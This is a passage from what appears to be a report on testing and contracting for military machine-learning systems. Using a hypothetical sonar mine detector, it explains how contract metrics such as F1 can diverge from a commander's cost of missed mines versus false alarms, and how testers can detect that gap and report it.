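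Giving a model access to the files does not remove the risk of hallucination. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that reported hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent for commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before they answer. Rates measured on legal, scientific or general-knowledge questions do not apply to military reports, so a programme has to measure its own.

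Naboulsi's three groups of questions are a useful pattern for such a test. Testers can ask about facts that appear in many reports, facts that appear in only one, and facts that appear in none. They should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and look up every cited report to check that it exists and supports the statement. They can then ask the officer how many correct statements would make up for one false one, and use the answer as the penalty. If the officer says nine, the testers should put that figure in the model's instructions and check whether the model declines to answer more often than it does at a penalty of 1.

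A high penalty for errors can also cause problems, because a model that answers "I don't know" to most questions saves the staff little work. If a commander asks whether the enemy may attack tonight, even a 10 per cent chance may be worth reporting, but a model with a penalty of 9 for errors would decline to say yes. It should instead report the possibility and its likelihood. Scoring that recognises only right, wrong and declined answers cannot credit this, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge when they call for evaluations that handle phrases like "I would guess". Intelligence staffs already use graded terms such as "likely", so testers can check how often the statements a model calls likely turn out to be true.

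### The gap in official test procedures

The Department of Defense operational test manual of December 2024 concentrates on supervised learning. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, though the department promises to update it when test procedures for them mature. A patrol boat trained by reinforcement learning or a generative summarising tool still needs operational testing, but the manual has no procedures written for such systems. The developmental testing guidebook, issued two months later, also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases.

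Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no new edition of the manual between January 2025 and 8 April 2026. This is weak evidence that none was published, because the log also omits the 2024 edition from its December 2024 entries. A new edition may also have appeared since April 2026. Without one, a programme manager who buys such a system will have to specify in the test and evaluation master plan which measures outside the reward the testers will use.

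## Contractor incentives and access to training information

A programme manager can put the right measures in the test plan and still receive the wrong model, because the contractor's engineers work to the contract. For example, a contract for a mine detector might require an F1 score of at least 0.75. If the engineers have 2,000 hours left, they can use them to raise F1 or to do work the contract doesn't mention, such as checking the calibration of scores near 0.02 or collecting recordings of a new type of mine. An honest and competent project leader will put most of the hours into F1, because the company won't be paid if the model falls short, and nobody outside the company would notice the other work. The leader may not know that the commander considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

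### The multitask incentive model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. A principal (here the programme office) pays an agent (the contractor) who divides effort among several tasks. Pay affects how the agent divides that effort as well as how hard the agent works. One of the paper's examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested in the exam.

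In the simplest version, the agent spends effort t₁ on a task that the principal can measure and t₂ on one that the principal can't. The principal pays a fixed amount plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The agent chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus the personal cost of the work, C(t₁, t₂), and the principal sets α with this in mind. If the measurement is exact, the best rate is

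α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of each kind of effort. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the cost, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort.

Suppose an hour spent on F1 is worth $200 to the mission, an hour spent on calibration is worth $300, and each extra hour on F1 displaces half an hour on calibration. The best rate is 200 − 0.5 × 300, or $50 an hour. If calibration were worth $400 an hour, the best rate would be zero. The displacement ratio can be negative, because some measured work makes the unmeasured work easier. For example, correcting mislabelled recordings might raise F1 and make calibration quicker, in which case the best rate would be above $200.

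Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not attention to detail, and a job without any attention to detail is worthless. If the builder can move hours freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why bonuses for timely completion are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

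A defence programme is usually closer to the commercial buyer. Testers can measure recall, calibration and performance on rare mines if they have enough labelled contacts, so the programme can often add the missing measures instead of giving up incentives. For work that is still hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the principal either restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A programme might pay one team according to the total cost of its model's errors, and pay another a fixed fee to collect recordings of rare mines.

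Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the model best suited to pay over a short period, such as a month or a year, and the agent in it makes a single choice of effort. It therefore leaves out the prospect of future contracts, which matters in defence because a contractor who hopes to win the next contract has a reason to do good work even if the current contract doesn't reward it.

### Thresholds, competitions and commercial models

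A pass-or-fail F1 threshold in a contract has most influence on a contractor who is just below it. Suppose the mine detector finds 84 of 100 mines with 46 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.73. The engineers raise the detector's decision threshold and get 76 hits and 26 false alarms, which lifts F1 to 0.75. The model now meets the contract, but the commander counts a missed mine as 50 false alarms, and on that basis its weighted error total has risen from 846 to 1,226. A contractor comfortably above the contract threshold has no such incentive and can turn to other work, whereas one paid for every point of F1 always has a reason to raise it further.

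In a competition, the contractor's score matters only relative to the other entries. Brown and colleagues note that scoring metrics can favour certain types of solution. A bidder who accepts a lower F1 score to miss fewer mines may lose to one who doesn't. The same pressure affected the xView2 damage contest, where at least one team chose its checkpoints using the contest's metric.

The vendor of a commercial model chose its training objective before the defence programme existed. Suppose a company trained a ship detector to count traffic for port operators, who consider a missed ship and a false alarm about equally bad. A navy then buys the detector to warn of small attack boats. The navy may be one customer among hundreds, so the vendor has little reason to retrain the model. If the product gives a score for each detection, the navy can at least lower the threshold to miss fewer boats.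 If it doesn't, the navy has to accept the balance between missed ships and false alarms that the vendor chose for port operators.

### What audits of defence contracts found

There is little direct evidence about machine learning contracts. Brown and colleagues reported that evaluation criteria strongly motivate developers. They also observed that the defence community had often failed to follow good evaluation practice, and thought this might be encouraging poor designs. These observations come from experienced practitioners, not from a count of programmes or a comparison of contracts.

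Most of the evidence concerns older kinds of defence contract and applies to machine learning only by analogy. The US government pays two types of performance fee. For an award fee, a board of officials judges the contractor's work, typically twice a year, and recommends a payment. For an incentive fee, a formula sets the payment, usually based on cost but sometimes on performance, such as missile range. A payment for each point of F1 score would therefore be an incentive fee.

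GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined a sample of 93 contracts from 597 with award or incentive fees. The median contract had paid 90 per cent of the available award fee, and the department had paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees in total, whether or not the programmes delivered what it wanted. Award criteria often covered how well managers responded to feedback or whether paperwork arrived on time. Incentive fees were more closely tied to results, but about half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts had missed their target price or were expected to.

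GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately* reports that Congress later cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million in one year because the programme office had carried unpaid fees forward. In *Why Didn't the DoD Defend their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?*, Gill (2011) described the 2005 audit as an indictment of the officials who set the fees and evaluated contractors subjectively.

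The 2005 audit supports the general warning that a fee can reward something other than the mission. But it doesn't show that contractors work hard on whatever earns money and neglect the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted. The auditors also cited decades of research finding that incentive fees do not consistently motivate contractors to control costs. If fees have so little influence, a badly chosen fee for F1 may do less harm than the theory implies. The acceptance threshold and the choice of winning bidder are probably stronger incentives, since the contractor's whole payment may depend on them.

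More recent audits cover AI purchases but not the effects of fees. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some officials struggled to get technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. Without such an expert, a programme office may not know to ask about the loss function. The auditors reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at agencies including the Department of Defense, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

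FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports that the auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Officials at every selected agency said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. The Department of Defense was one of four agencies that did not require staff to collect lessons, so a programme that writes a good clause on data rights or testing may have no regular way to share it. The auditors also thought that buying AI as a service can often be preferable, because officials told them that the vendor's service affects results more than the algorithm does. A service contract helps with an objective mismatch if it obliges the vendor to retune the model for the mission. If the vendor updates one model for all its customers, the implied cost ratio could change without programme staff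 knowing.

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 also prioritizes faster AI development, according to GAO. Delivery dates are easy to measure, so the multitask model implies that a contract rewarding early delivery needs either equally clear measures of misses and false alarms or a firm minimum standard for them.

### How developers fit a shared test set

A contractor that has the test set can overstate a model's performance without cheating. Suppose the government gives a contractor a test set with 100 mines, and the contractor trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would find 80 per cent of mines in the field. By chance, the number a version finds in the test typically differs from 80 by about 4. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will find about 87. The contractor delivers that version and reports a recall of 0.87, but its recall in the field is 0.80.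 Real versions share many errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller.

Repeated testing has the same effect. Brown and colleagues describe a cycle in which the developer may revise a model after an evaluation and resubmit it until the evaluator is satisfied. Even a contractor who never sees the test contacts learns from each new score which changes to keep. A contractor who has the contacts can also look up the missed mines and add similar recordings to the training data. Brown and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, an evaluator who relies on accuracy on a known test set may select a model that has memorised it.

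The effect of reusing a test set varies. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used to compare models for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which the team attributed mainly to slightly harder images, but the models ranked in much the same order. But ImageNet's test set has tens of thousands of images, and a set with 100 mines is much easier to fit by chance.

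The Department of Defense operational test manual addresses the problem with an independent test set, separate from the one that developers and testers share. The independent set must represent operations, draw on existing scenarios such as defence planning scenarios, and include examples unlike the training data. It should grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data.

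The manual requires that the independent set have no instance in common with the other sets, but this still allows near-duplicates. Two sonar recordings of the same practice mine from slightly different angles are different instances, but a model that has trained on one will probably recognise the other. Testers can avoid this by using different sites and dates for the independent set. The set also becomes less independent each time testers report a score and let the contractor try again. Adding new mines between rounds helps, as does telling the contractor only whether the model passed.

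### Information the contract should secure

The programme needs to know how the contractor trained and selected the model, and usually has to buy that information. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that the Department of Defense may not have access to companies' training and test data. The department may also have sensitive data that it cannot give to the companies.

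| Information | Why the programme needs it | Likely sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function, including class weights, resampling and any focal loss setting | To see which errors training penalised, and to turn scores back into probabilities | Low for a standard loss, high for a new one |
| Metric used to select the delivered model | A poor metric can undo the effect of a good loss | Low |
| Training history, including the settings and versions tried and each checkpoint's results | To find out whether an earlier checkpoint suits the mission better, and how far selection may have inflated the reported score | Medium |
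| Score for every test contact before any threshold or filter | To calculate total cost at any cost ratio | Low |
| Decision threshold and how the contractor chose it | To calculate the implied cost ratio | Low |
| Training and validation data, including the share of targets and the origin of synthetic data | To correct the scores for a different lane, and to check which conditions the data cover | High |

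The operational test manual tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms for access to information including training and validation data, trained models and training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's results. Its example of a training method is the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings that control learning. A contractor could supply those and leave out the loss or the selection metric, so the contract should name both. The contract should also specify more than "the weights", because engineers use that word for both a model's parameters and the class weights in a loss. A contractor could arguably comply by delivering only the parameters.

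Even with a legal right to training information, a programme cannot obtain what the contractor did not keep. Developers often delete old checkpoints to save storage. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that the contractor's development process determines which performance data are kept, and that the programme has to negotiate for information about that process. The contract should therefore specify which records the contractor must keep, and when and in what format it must deliver them.

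### Intellectual property and the price of information

Contractors have good reasons to withhold some training information. A company may have spent years finding a loss function that works on sonar, or building software that produces realistic synthetic mines. If the government passed the details to a competitor, even by accident, the company could lose its advantage in the next competition. US defence procurement rules have traditionally linked the government's rights in technical data and software to who paid for their development. When the contractor paid, the government usually gets much narrower rights, and commercial software normally comes with the vendor's own licence.

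The guidebook suggests treating access to training information partly as a question of price. A programme can ask for bids with different levels of information sharing. Testers can then estimate how much faster or cheaper each level would make testing, and advise on how it would affect the validity of the results. Figures in this hypothetical example are in millions of dollars.

| What the bidder shares | Bid | Government testing | Expected cost of late retraining | Total |
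|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections only | 10.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| Scores and threshold as well | 10.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 13.6 |
| Training records and data as well | 11.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 13.4 |

If the programme counts only the bid and the testing, the middle option is cheapest at $12.4 million, compared with $13.1 million for full disclosure. The fourth column assumes that finding an objective mismatch late would cost $10 million and has a 20, 12 or 3 per cent chance of happening, depending on what the bidder shares. Full disclosure is then slightly cheaper, but these probabilities are guesses, and a small change would reverse the order. The case for buying scores and the threshold is much stronger, because they cost little and save a lot in either calculation. According to the guidebook, the value of information depends heavily on the system.

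Bidders also have a reason to offer access cheaply while they are still competing. After the award, the programme depends on one company, which can charge more or refuse. The guidebook recommends that testers contribute to early notices such as requests for information, so that companies know what the government will expect before they bid.

The government and the contractor can also agree to limit who sees the training records. Government testers might inspect them at the contractor's premises without taking copies, or an independent laboratory might examine them under a confidentiality agreement. This protects the contractor better than delivering everything. It is less useful if the navy wants another company to retrain the model a few years later, because that company cannot see the records.

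### A clause with a cost ratio and a recall floor

A contract can state the commander's priorities directly. For the mine survey, a first draft might read:

> The model must find at least 95 per cent of the mines in the independent test set. Its error score is 50 × misses + false alarms, scaled to a survey of 10,000 contacts that includes 100 mines. The government will pay a fee of $1,000 for each point the score is below 400.

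Of the three original models, only Model B meets the recall floor. Its total cost is 182, so the contractor earns a fee of $218,000. Each extra mine found adds $50,000 to the fee and each false alarm avoided adds $1,000, so the engineers face the same trade-off as the commander.

The floor can conflict with the ratio. A model with 6 misses and no false alarms has a total cost of 300 but fails the floor, while one with 4 misses and 150 false alarms has a total cost of 350 and passes. Under the floor, the programme accepts 150 extra false alarms to avoid 2 misses, a ratio of 75 false alarms per miss. The commander should see this example and either confirm the floor or lower it.

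The draft also has a serious loophole. A program that reports every contact as a mine finds all 100 and makes 9,900 false alarms. It earns no fee, but it passes the recall floor, so the contractor still collects the basic price. The clause therefore needs a maximum total cost, such as 400, as a condition of acceptance. Other loopholes are less obvious:

| How a contractor could exploit the clause | Amendment |
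|---|---|
| Discard faint echoes before they become contacts, so that mines among them never count as misses | Count misses against all the mines known to be in the test area |
| Mark one large area instead of several separate objects, so that many false alarms count as one | Limit the size of the area that each report may cover |
| Ignore a rare type of mine that makes up less than 5 per cent of the test set | Set a separate recall floor for each type that matters |
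| Submit one model after another until one passes by luck | Limit the number of attempts and use new mines for each |

The last row matters even if everyone is honest. A model that finds 92 per cent of mines in the long run has about an 18 per cent chance of passing a test that requires it to find at least 95 out of 100. With three attempts, each on new mines, its chance of passing at least once is about 45 per cent. A larger test set reduces this risk.

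Even the amended clause omits some things the navy needs, such as clear documentation and a model that engineers can retrain quickly. A large fee for low total cost could draw effort away from both. The programme can keep the fee small compared with the basic price, and make payment conditional on documentation and a demonstration of retraining.

The commander's ratio may also change during the contract. If the contractor has to deliver the model's unthresholded scores, the programme can set a new threshold without amending the contract. If the programme expects the ratio to vary between 20 and 80, it can base the fee on the average total cost at several ratios in that range, each with a suitable threshold. This gives the contractor a reason to make the model work well throughout the range.

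It is usually better for a programme office to set a limit on the model's total error, weighted by mission priority, leave the choice of loss function to the engineers, and require them to disclose it. If the office instead prescribes the loss function, for example cross-entropy with a weight of 50 on mines, the weight may have little effect in a large network, and the contractor can blame the government for a poor result.

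## How testers find a mismatch and report it to the programme manager

Once a contractor has disclosed the loss function, selection metric and threshold, testers have to work out whether those choices suit the mission, then report the answer in a form the programme manager can act on. Official guidance gives them this task but leaves most of the method to them.

### What official guidance asks for

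The Department of Defense guidebook lists checks for testers at each stage of a model's development. When developers specify the model, testers should learn its objective function and verify that the function fits the operational goals and trade-offs. During training, testers may need to know exactly which metric the developers optimised. When developers assess the trained model, testers should verify that the objective function and the metrics reflect how much warfighters value precision relative to recall. According to the guidebook, judging a model by the wrong metric "can be more harmful than using no metric at all". Developers should also explain how they divided the data into training, validation and test sets.

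One passage gives developmental testers the job of verifying that training metrics align with mission goals, and another gives it to programme officials and subject-matter experts, so it is less clear who makes the final check. Each group could assume that the other has done it, so the test and evaluation master plan should name one person to do it. These passages also contain no numerical test of alignment, so a tester could read that the contractor uses F1 to "balance" precision and recall, see nothing wrong, and record the check as complete.

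The Department of Defense's operational test manual has more force than the guidebook, which is advisory. The manual requires the master plan to include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how the programme will derive further metrics to suit the mission. A working group that includes AI experts must help determine the metrics. The manual also makes the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on testing AI. Testers can start with two questions from the guidebook's checklist: are a classifier's accuracy, precision and recall consistent with its mission, and did users help define the metrics for the whole system?

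*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), a 2024 directive from the UK Ministry of Defence, recommends but does not require that developers justify and document the performance measures they use to optimise a design. Testers may get further with its rule on behaviour that a system learns from data, which requires the project to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. If that requirement is a lane safe for ships, a tester could argue that a high F1 score does not demonstrate that the lane is safe. The cover note describes the directive as an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024.

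### Finding the implied cost ratio

Suppose the contractor for the mine survey delivers Model A and discloses the choices in the table. Testers can convert two of those choices into cost ratios using the earlier formulas for F1 and decision thresholds.

| Contractor's choice | Calculation | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy without class weights or resampling | None, because this loss covers every ratio | No single value |
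| Selection by F1, with a best score of 0.70 | (2 − 0.70) / 0.70 | 1.86 |
| Threshold of 0.35 on calibrated scores | (1 − 0.35) / 0.35 | 1.86 |

After further interviews, the commander has given a wider range, in which a missed mine is as bad as 20 to 100 false alarms. Even the lower figure is 11 times the contractor's. This gap is a strong warning but does not yet prove a mismatch, because a metric with the wrong ratio can still pick the right model. To prove one, the tester has to compare actual models, including those the contractor rejected. If the contractor has deleted Model B and its results, the tester can show that Model A does badly but not that a better metric would have led to a better choice.

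### Comparing models across the commander's range

The guidebook suggests plotting an ROC curve, which shows the share of mines a model reports against the share of harmless contacts it reports. The curve is hard to read when targets are rare. Model A reports 0.3 per cent of the harmless contacts and Model B 0.8 per cent, so both sit at the far left of the plot despite a difference of 52 dives. The curve also leaves out how serious each type of error is.

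Decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for medical predictions in 2006, include it. They show a quantity called net benefit over a range of cost ratios. For a cost ratio *R*,

net benefit = hits − false alarms / R

Vickers and Elkin also divide by the number of cases and write 1/R as t/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold for that ratio. The table gives the net benefit, in mines, for the survey of 10,000 contacts.

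| Cost ratio | 1 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Model B | 16 | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| Model C | 52 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Report every contact | −9,800 | −395 | −98 | 1 |
| Report nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a ratio of 20, Model B is as useful as a list of 93.9 mines with no false alarms. Net benefit always ranks models in the same order as total cost, but it also makes them easy to compare with two policies that need no model, which are sending divers to all 10,000 contacts and sending them to none. At a ratio of 100, sending divers to every contact is already slightly better than sending them to none. Above about 330, sending them to every contact would also be better than using Model A.

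The table keeps each model's threshold fixed, which is the right way to judge a product as delivered. A tester who has the scores can draw a second curve for each model, resetting the threshold at every ratio. The distance between a model's two curves is the gain from a new threshold. If Model A's second curve comes close to Model B's, the programme can keep Model A and change only its threshold.

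When the number of mines is uncertain, cost curves are more useful. Drummond and Holte, who described them in 2006, combined the cost ratio and the proportion of mines, p, on one axis:

x = pR / (pR + 1 − p)

The other axis is a scaled cost:

scaled cost = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that the model reports. Each model with a fixed threshold is a straight line on this plot, and the lines for Models A and B cross where x is about 0.018. This crossing corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.86 with 100 mines among 10,000 contacts, about 19 with 10 mines, and about 37 with 5 mines. Model B is therefore better across the commander's whole range only if the lane has roughly 10 or more mines per 10,000 contacts. A tester should include that condition in the finding, because intelligence staff may expect fewer mines than that.

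### Checking that the difference is real

Model A found 70 of the 100 test mines, but its recall over all such mines could be somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's interval, a standard method from 1927, gives a plausible range. If a model finds a share q of n mines, the limits are

[q + z²/(2n) ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval is about 0.60 to 0.78 for Model A and 0.93 to 0.99 for Model B. As a severe check, the tester can give Model A the top of its interval and Model B the bottom. At a cost ratio of 20, the total costs are then about 470 and 222, so Model B still wins.

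The two models processed the same mines, so the tester can also count the mines that only one model found. Model B missed only 2 mines, so Model A found at most 2 that Model B missed, while Model B found at least 28 that Model A missed. Two equally good models would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a million tests.

With only 10 test mines, a result of 7 against 10 would not establish which model is better. If two equally good models disagreed on 3 mines, one of them would get all 3 right a quarter of the time. The tester should then report a concern about the metric and ask for more test mines before recommending a different model.

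The formulas assume that each mine is a separate piece of evidence. A hundred recordings of the same ten practice mines contain much less information than recordings of a hundred different mines, so the true interval would be wider. If the tester chose Model B after rejecting many other models, Model B needs a second test on new mines to rule out a lucky score.

### Mismatch, poor data or a weak model

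Total cost can be high even if the contractor chose the right objective. The training data may not resemble the lane, or the sonar may not be able to tell a buried mine from a rock. The pattern of results usually helps testers tell the possible causes apart.

| Result | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same model has a much lower total cost at another threshold | Threshold | Move the threshold |
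| A rejected model has a much lower total cost across the commander's range | Selection metric | Deliver the other model |
| All candidates rank mines badly near the mission threshold, but a version with more weight on misses does better | Loss function | Retrain with weights |
| The model does well on the contractor's data and badly on the independent test set | Overfitting, or data unlike the mission | Collect better data |
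| Every version does badly, even on its own training data | Model too simple, or a sensor that cannot separate mines from rocks | Use a larger model or a better sensor |

To test whether the original loss is at fault, the contractor needs to train several models with it and several with a weighted loss, because, as the Department of Defense manual notes, the same training data can produce different models on different runs. If five models trained with the original loss each miss between 20 and 35 mines, and five trained with the weighted loss each miss between 8 and 14, the original loss is very probably at fault. If the ranges overlap heavily, the contractor needs more runs or a different explanation.

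Causes can also combine. Model A might have a poor threshold for sand and too little training data for mud. Lowering the threshold would reduce the misses on sand but mostly add false alarms in mud. Testers can discover this by repeating the comparison for each type of seabed, as long as each has enough mines.

### Testing with only the system's outputs

When the government cannot query the model separately, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends tests for typical machine learning failures, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input, poor worst-case performance and unwanted bias. It also suggests simulation to expose rare failures. It does not name a wrong balance between misses and false alarms as a failure, so testers have to add their own check for it.

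Testers can start by replaying labelled recordings through the whole system and counting its errors. These counts are enough to calculate the total cost of the errors across the commander's range of cost ratios. If the console has a sensitivity control, testers can repeat the run at the next more sensitive setting. Suppose the factory setting finds 70 mines with 30 false alarms, and the more sensitive setting finds 78 mines with 70 false alarms. The second setting finds 8 more mines but raises 40 more false alarms, or 5 for each extra mine. A manufacturer who considered a missed mine worse than 5 false alarms should have chosen the more sensitive setting, so the factory setting implies a cost ratio of at most 5.

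If the system has no sensitivity control, testers can look at groups of similar contacts. Suppose 100 contacts have the same size and echo strength, 20 of them are mines, and the system reports none. Reporting them all would find 20 mines and raise 80 false alarms, so for this group the system acts as if a missed mine were less than four times as bad as a false alarm. This may not reflect anyone's priorities, because the model may have failed to learn that such contacts are dangerous. Testers should therefore first ask for the model's scores, which would show whether a new threshold is enough.

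### A sample finding

A programme manager has to decide quickly and may know little about machine learning. The finding should therefore begin with the mismatch's effect on the mission and fit on half a page, with the curves and formulas in an annex.

> The test team recommends Model B for clearing a lane before a convoy, although only Model A meets the contract. In a test on 10,000 contacts, Model A missed 30 of 100 mines and raised 30 false alarms, while Model B missed 2 mines and raised 82 false alarms. The contractor trained both models and compared them by F1 score. Both score 0.70, and the contractor selected Model A because it alone meets the required minimum of 0.70 for both precision and recall. At that score, F1 treats a missed mine as about as bad as 2 false alarms, but the commander considers it as bad as 20 to 100. Across the commander's range, Model A's errors are as harmful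 as 630 to 3,030 false alarms, and Model B's as harmful as 122 to 282. Model A would be better only if a missed mine were as bad as fewer than 1.86 false alarms. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95 per cent interval for recall is 0.60 to 0.78 for Model A and 0.93 to 0.99 for Model B. The conclusion assumes at least 10 mines per 10,000 contacts and enough divers to check 180 contacts. Model B's precision is 0.54, so the programme would need to relax the precision requirement. The contractor freezes the software on 14 March, and a later change would delay operational testing.

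The ratio of 1.86 shows how far off the commander's figure of 100 would have to be to change the recommendation. A programme manager who thinks 100 is exaggerated can see that 20, or even 5, would lead to the same choice. The finding also makes clear that the contractor did what the contract required. If the tester presented the mismatch as the contractor's failure, the company would dispute it and the discussion would move from mines to liability.

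### The options and who decides

The programme manager also needs alternatives to the recommendation. The costs and times in this table are hypothetical. We assume that the second search finds half of the missed mines and adds 30 false alarms.

| Option | Total cost at ratios of 20 to 100 | Money and time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Model A's threshold by one step | 510 to 2,270 | $20,000, one week | Programme manager, with the commander's agreement |
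| Deliver Model B | 122 to 282 | $150,000, three weeks | Programme manager, after the requirement's owner relaxes the precision minimum |
| Retrain with more weight on misses | Unknown until tested | $1.2 million, four months | Programme manager, and whoever controls the extra funds |
| Search every lane twice | 360 to 1,560 | One extra day per lane | Commander |
| Accept the risk | 630 to 3,030 | Nothing now | Official with authority over the risk, after consulting the commander |

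Model B is the best option if the system can accept it. A checklist in *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) covers whether a programme has the capability and procedures to swap the model. Without them, replacing Model A could take months of software work, and a lower threshold would be sensible in the meantime.

Searching twice costs the programme office nothing, which could make it attractive to a programme manager with a tight budget. But it adds a day to the navy's work in every lane for as long as the system is in service, so the tester should show that added time next to the programme's own costs. The second search also helps less than it appears to if the model misses the same buried mines both times. A programme manager usually cannot accept a serious safety risk alone. Under long-standing US practice, such decisions go to more senior officials and involve the users who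 will bear the risk.

### When to raise it and through which channels

A mismatch is easiest to fix if testers raise it before training, when an engineer can change the selection metric or a class weight in minutes. According to the guidebook, developers choose the objective function when they first specify the model, along with its inputs, outputs and general form. A tester who waits for a finished model has missed that stage. Pomales argues more generally that early, repeated evaluation gives a programme time to correct problems and shows programme managers the risks early.

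The master plan is a good place to start, because the manual already requires it to cover metrics suited to the mission. A tester can add the commander's range to the plan and name total cost as one of those metrics. After the contract is awarded, the working group is the natural place to raise a concern, because the manual requires the group to inform contracts and record issues from operational testing. A formal finding is for problems that these discussions have not resolved, or that appear only when the contractor delivers test results.

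Testers can ask the contractor's engineers questions but should not tell them to change the model. In US programmes, only a contracting officer can change the terms of a contract. An engineer who adds a class weight at a tester's suggestion may do work that the government has not agreed to pay for, or cause the model to fall below the F1 score that the contract still requires.

### If the programme manager declines

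A programme manager may have good reasons to say no. The commander's range may come from a single interview, or another system may replace the detector within a year. The tester should ask for the reason in writing and attach it to the finding. Later readers can then see whether the programme manager disputed the evidence or accepted the risk.

The finding can still reach other people. Under the manual, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering independently analyses test data for many of the programmes under developmental test oversight and advises the official who approves each programme's next phase. Operational testers will also encounter the problem, because they must evaluate the consequences of system errors. A test in a realistic lane should show that Model A misses about 30 of every 100 mines, whatever its F1 score.

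The manual also requires a model card, a short document on a model's capabilities, limitations and performance. Model A's card should include a plain warning that the system misses about three mines in ten and that its threshold suits missions where a missed mine is about twice as bad as a false alarm. A commander who reads this can order a second search even if the programme never changes the model. The tester cannot overrule the programme manager, but the commander and the approving official should both know the risk before they accept the system.

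### Do testers lose their independence?

Some testers may object to any role in shaping the training objective. A tester who recommends a weight of 50 on mines and later tests the resulting model is partly marking their own work. If the model fails, the tester may be slow to report it, and the contractor can answer that it followed the tester's advice.

Official practice already accepts some of this risk. The guidebook makes early involvement a main theme, and the manual has operational test organisations help shape contracts. A tester can also limit the conflict by passing on the commander's ratio and reporting each model's total cost without recommending a loss function, so that the contractor remains responsible for how it trains the model. The UK Ministry of Defence directive adds further protection by having a separate team verify performance with its own data.

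More seriously, total cost, like a reward, stops being an independent check once the contractor works to improve it. Operational testers should therefore keep their own measure, such as the number of mines left after the divers finish, and apply it in a lane the contractor has not seen.

The objection is weak for developmental testers, because their job is to inform the designers, and staying silent only delays the fix until it is expensive. It is stronger for operational testers, whose conclusions matter because they had no part in the design. Giving the two jobs to different people largely solves this, but a programme needs enough qualified people to do it.

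### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has fewer qualified people than it used to. The Department of Defense's 2025 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, cut the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff, citing redundant and non-essential functions. According to Military Times, the memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

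GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and some had to oversee programmes in fields they did not know. A halt to a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The naval warfare section, the most relevant to a mine detector, went from 15 authorised civilian positions to 6, and had 8 by January 2026. The sections in GAO's table add up to 89 positions before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126, of which 106 were filled, so the two totals probably do not count the same posts.

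These accounts describe a gap in electronic warfare expertise and give no separate figures for machine learning. Still, a reviewer must understand the assumptions behind F1 to notice that it is wrong for a mission, and an officer with too many programmes in unfamiliar fields is less likely to do so. Many systems may never reach such a reviewer. Military Times reports that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Some of its staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

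Operational testing survived the cuts because the armed services have their own test organisations. The US Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, which DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony* describes as the service's sole independent command for such work. It would still be responsible for evaluating a mine detector, but the navy may lose a second opinion from outside the service that is buying the system. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E maintained that it had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations.

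### Why public cases are hard to find

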